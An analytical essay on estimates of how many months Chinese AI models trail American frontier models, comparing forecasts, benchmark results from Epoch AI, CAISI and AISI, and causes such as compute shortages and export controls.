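Li's "one or two months" is hard to reconcile with the release dates. Baidu presented Ernie Bot 106 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. If Ernie Bot had only matched the original ChatGPT, it would already have been three and a half months behind, so a lag of two months would require it to have been better.

Li had said Baidu's model was equal to the ChatGPT of January. His interview was on 24 March, so the "two" months in his answer, not the "one", fit his own account. This reading makes the claim consistent, but whether it was true depends on Baidu's internal scoring.

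As a forecast, the two-month figure meant that Baidu would catch up with ChatGPT by late May. Baidu did not announce that it had overtaken GPT-3.5 until late June. In Epoch AI's table, the first Chinese model to overtake GPT-3.5 is Yi-34B, in November. However, the table's score for GPT-3.5 comes from versions released in June 2023 or later, so a Chinese model may have matched the original sooner. Two months was far too short an estimate for catching up with GPT-4, which was released ten days before the interview appeared.

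| Estimate | As a lag on that date | As catch-up time with one model | As time to draw level with the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, March 2023: two to three years | right if GLM-130B was China's best; far too long if Ernie Bot matched GPT-3.5 | too long: 14 to 18 months for GPT-4 | too short |
| Zhou, November 2023: one to one and a half years | about right: 11 months | slightly too long: 7 to 10 months for GPT-4 Turbo | too short |
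| Li, March 2023: one or two months | too short against ChatGPT at its launch; possible against the January version | too short for GPT-3.5, even by Baidu's account | far too short |

### What moves the answer

All these verdicts depend on which models Epoch AI has scored. Its table lacks Ernie 4.0, for example, which scored just below GPT-4 Turbo in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's January 2024 test. Anyone who trusts that test's total score, despite the model's weakness in reasoning, could date the catch-up with GPT-4 to that month or earlier, at most ten months after GPT-4's release. Adding missing models can only make the catch-up date earlier, which would make Zhou's forecast look even more pessimistic.

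Counting from the end of training instead of the release makes the gap longer. According to the system card OpenAI published with GPT-4, the model finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. The Chinese releases of May and September 2024 came 21 to 25 months after that, which is close to Zhou's "two years". The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Chinese models had also finished training some time before their release, and a proper count would use the same event on both sides. It also doesn't make his forecast correct, since he made it in March 2023 and it has to be counted from then. Still, OpenAI's real head start was longer than the release dates suggest, because they understate the lead of a company that holds back a finished model for testing.

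The choice of test also matters, and in 2023 language made that choice especially difficult. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) reviewed 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022 and found that developers had trained and tested many of them only in Chinese. Such models are at a disadvantage on English benchmarks, as GPT-4 is on Chinese ones. In June 2023, Baidu announced that Ernie 3.5 beat GPT-4 at several Chinese-language skills, which implied a catch-up time of three and a half months for those skills.

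Ding and Xiao themselves judged that the best Chinese models were "not far behind", partly because of the models' size. Huawei's PanGu-α came out in April 2021 with 207 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, so China took eleven months to match GPT-3 in size. It took about 27 months to match GPT-3 in accuracy, with GLM-130B. Size was a poor guide in this case because, as Ding and Xiao report, Huawei's team stopped training early, after only 40 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads).

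Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which raises the models' scores more than their ability. Epoch AI acknowledges some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so its index may understate how far behind those models are. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high place in Arena's vote-based ranking may also partly reflect adaptation to the site.

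*How far behind are open models?* gives an idea of the size of this effect. It uses nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open models were four to six months behind the best closed models on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. This difference of about four months is for open and closed models, not Chinese and American ones, and comes from a later period than GPT-4's. But if public benchmarks understated the lag of the Chinese models of 2024 by as much, the time taken to catch up with GPT-4 would rise from 14–18 months to 18–22 months. The latest catch-up date would then be January 2025, two months before the earliest date Zhou's forecast allowed.

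## Claims since DeepSeek that China is only months behind

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 competed with o1, then OpenAI's best model of that kind. DeepSeek said it had trained R1 more cheaply than its Western rivals trained their models, and on less advanced chips. The following week Nvidia, the American company whose chips most developers want for training, lost $593 billion in market value. That was the largest such loss in US history, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025).

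R1 cast doubt on the belief that American chip sanctions were holding China back, and it was close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts its release 130 days after that of the first closed model of the same level. DeepSeek had already come close with V3, an ordinary chatbot model from December 2024. V3 scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on a composite of four benchmarks in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*.

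According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release, so anyone who judged China's position that winter did so when it looked unusually strong.

### The claims and the questions behind them

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who runs the start-up 01.AI, told Reuters in March 2025 that China was "probably three months behind in some of the core technologies" and ahead in some specific areas, such as infrastructure software. He said it had previously had "a six to nine month gap" and been behind in everything. The Edge Malaysia carried the interview under the headline *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US to three months* (2025), which omits Lee's qualification that the three-month gap applied to some core technologies.

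Without that word, the claim is too strong. If no better Chinese model had come out since R1, the lag on the day of the interview was 194 days, which is within Lee's earlier range of six to nine months. Lee was also shifting 01.AI from building its own leading models to helping customers use existing ones, a business that benefits when Chinese models have a good reputation.

In May 2025 Recorded Future, a security company, judged that Chinese models were "likely" three to six months behind, based on benchmarks, experts' assessments and public Elo scores (chess-style ratings). In a broader assessment that also considered investment, talent, chips and the spread of AI through the economy, it concluded that China was unlikely to overtake the United States for any sustained period by 2030.

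Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke of "a matter of months" in a CNBC interview in January 2026. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) took this to mean that China would close the gap within months. Hassabis later put the gap at about six months and called the reaction to DeepSeek excessive, which suggests that he had meant how far behind China was, not when it would catch up.

Six months was a reasonable figure, if a little short. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released later that January, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147.3, and its GPT-5, released that August, scored 150.0. American models therefore passed K2.5's level between those two releases, six to nine months before K2.5 appeared.

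That same month, some Chinese developers sounded much gloomier. At a meeting in Beijing, Justin Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, was asked how likely a Chinese company was to overtake the American leaders in the next three to five years. He answered "below 20 percent" and added that even 20 percent was very optimistic, according to CNN's John Liu in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), told the meeting that the performance gap "may be widening".

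These remarks are compatible with the optimistic ones, although newspapers contrasted them. Lin was talking about who would lead, and a gap of a few months can be permanent, as Robin Li had suggested in 2023 with his "perhaps never". Tang was talking about whether the gap was widening or narrowing, and did not say how large it was. His remark conflicts with Recorded Future's view that the lag was shortening, but the two statements were made eight months apart and both could have been true at the time.

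Zhipu sounded more confident by June 2026, when its chief executive told Elon Musk that the company's GLM models would be "Mythos-class" before the first quarter of 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*). Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so he was promising to catch up in less than nine months. In September, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported Mozilla's estimate that the gap was four months.

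### Test results

The largest recent estimate of the gap comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which tested the new open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model performed about as well as GPT-5 and was therefore about eight months behind. In DeepSeek's own results, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

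CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing faults in real software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (unpublished) | rewriting a program in another language | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| FrontierScience | olympiad and research-level science | 74 | 72 | 79 |
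| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (unpublished) | abstract puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | competition mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | competition mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |

CAISI combined them using the same kind of formula as Epoch AI, but applied it to single tasks and left out the slope, so it treats every task as separating strong models from weak ones equally sharply. On its scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

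The weighting has a large effect. CAISI weighted all fields equally, and all benchmarks equally within each field. Of the nine benchmarks, the single ones for hacking and abstract puzzles therefore count for 20 percent each, while the three mathematics contests share 20 percent. DeepSeek's model is far behind on hacking, puzzles and PortBench, which together make up half the total. On the other six benchmarks, it is close to Opus 4.6 or ahead of it.

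Eight months is arguably too long an estimate for the gap in mathematics and science. But all three models score above 90 percent in the mathematics contests, so those scores can't show much of a gap.

One objection is that outsiders cannot check the unpublished tests. CAISI built PortBench itself and had not released it, and CAISI is hardly neutral. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates", as quoted in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

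CAISI replies that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance rather than picking them by their results. It also ran DeepSeek's model on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty setup less likely. Keeping a test secret also prevents developers from training on its questions.

The objection has some force, but only PortBench, with a tenth of the weight, depends entirely on CAISI's word. The abstract puzzles come from the independent ARC Prize Foundation. The hacking benchmark is public, and DeepSeek's model does badly on it too. The longer lag on private benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?* is consistent with these results.

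Two months later CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had released on 16 June. Overall it performed similarly to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking it performed similarly to Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of four months. The overall lag is not directly comparable with CAISI's spring figure for DeepSeek, which was two months longer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) lists no abstract puzzles among its benchmarks, and these were one of DeepSeek's weakest fields.

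Zhipu itself had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. On PortBench it scored 42 percent to Opus 4.8's 61.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GLM-5.2 on hacking, using its own tasks, and found it comparable to Opus 4.6. Two governments' testers have now found the same four-month gap using different tasks, so the figure is fairly solid for short hacking problems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also covers a harder test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

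AISI's range of four to seven months comes from these two kinds of test. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed. But AISI warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps it had seen from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

By autumn there was evidence on both sides. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's next model could, like Mythos Preview, build complete software attacks on its own. This came five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and, at least for this one skill, well before the Zhipu chief executive's deadline. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it had little to gain from overstating what Zhipu's model could do.

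But a model can do the same kind of work as another without doing it equally well. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The most favourable recent figure is Raschka's, from 3 December 2026. On an index built for comparing models over time, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By then, Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 368 points.

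### Why careful figures range from three to eight months

| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | open-weight models, many benchmarks | 3 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | open-weight models, many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
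| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | about 3 months |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from differences in the tasks tested. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking problems, six months behind overall and nearly seven behind on a long attack. Results were also uneven when CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The model beat GPT-5 in one mathematics contest, 93 percent to 92, but lost on a hacking benchmark, 40 to 74. Chinese models do best on self-contained questions with a clear answer and worse on long pieces of work.

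Hacking tests can also mislead as a guide to general ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's skill at writing working attacks before releasing the weights. Its score on a hacking test would therefore reflect that precaution as well as Moonshot's technical ability.

The choice between public and private tests matters about as much. DeepSeek V4 Pro was two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report and eight months behind on CAISI's. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores (quoted in 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*). If he is right, private tests come closer to measuring the differences users would notice.

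Most of these figures are for open-weight models rather than Chinese models specifically, but the distinction made little difference in 2026 because the best open-weight model was usually Chinese. In Epoch AI's data from May, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba offers only through its own service, scored 149.1. The best American open-weight model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months further behind than Kimi.

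The estimated lag can vary by weeks depending on the date used. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to paying developers on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. Counting to 4 November, when the weights came out, gives a lag of 64 days, and counting to 3 December gives 93, though the model did not change.

Differences in score can change even faster, so a headline from October and one from December could give opposite impressions of the same Chinese model. On launch day, K3.1 Pro was second only to Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, three points behind, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The index sometimes changes its tests, which may explain part of the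 wider gap, but new American models had also come out in between.

Public comparisons also miss models that American companies have not released. Raschka points out that these companies may have reached a given score earlier in private. Mythos Preview is a partial example, since Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on CAISI's test of building attacks, compared with 21 percent for GLM-5.2.

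A powerful secret model lengthens the lag only if American developers had a model as good as China's current best well before they released one that good. OpenAI had GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it, but Chinese developers also hold finished models back for a while, and nobody outside the companies knows both delays.

### Causes of the gap

Chinese developers mostly blame a shortage of computing power. Lin said that OpenAI, Anthropic and other American companies were putting "massive compute into next-gen research", while Chinese ones were "relatively stretched thin". Part of the problem is money, because Chinese start-ups have fewer investors to turn to. This pushed Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax to go public in January 2026, earlier than their American rivals. Zhipu raised $560 million and MiniMax raised $620 million.

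American export controls make the shortage worse. They bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips and keep chipmaking equipment out of China, so domestic manufacturers cannot make up the shortfall. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge, told Liu that the developers' problem with Chinese chips is that "they can't get the volume".

Lambert found it surprising that the gap had not grown as American spending pulled ahead, particularly from the second half of 2025 onwards. It should have grown if computing power decided everything. Lee's explanation was that sanctions were a "double edged sword", which caused short-term trouble but forced Chinese companies to develop more efficient methods.

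Learning from the leader is probably at least as important. Recorded Future noted that Chinese companies had become good at adopting techniques from American and domestic competitors, and it advised Western companies to guard against distillation. Zhou Hongyi also gave distillation part of the credit for China's progress. Followers can avoid many of the leader's failed experiments, and using a published method or training on a competitor's answers costs far less than discovering the same thing from scratch.

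This kind of imitation would explain why the lag has stayed at some months for so long. A company needs time to study a new model and train its own, so it stays at least that far behind, and it has nothing to copy once it catches up. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed developers may gain a hard-to-copy advantage by training their models directly on user feedback.

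Hassabis attributed China's shortage of original breakthroughs to "mindset" and said the country had yet to produce anything comparable to the transformer. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, similarly argued at the Beijing meeting that China has plenty of talent but too few people willing to take risks.

Lin's explanation is more convincing for the current gap. Testing uncertain ideas takes a lot of computing power, and a company that barely has enough for its next product will not use much of it on experiments that may fail. Culture may matter too, but it is hard to tell how much while the shortage lasts.

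The shortage may soon get worse. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times cited unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely.

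Such a delay would lengthen the lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last, because the lag grows by a day for every day without a better Chinese model. The wait between releases adds three months to the lag on average if a model comes out every six months, and six months if one comes out every year, unless another Chinese company releases something better in the meantime.
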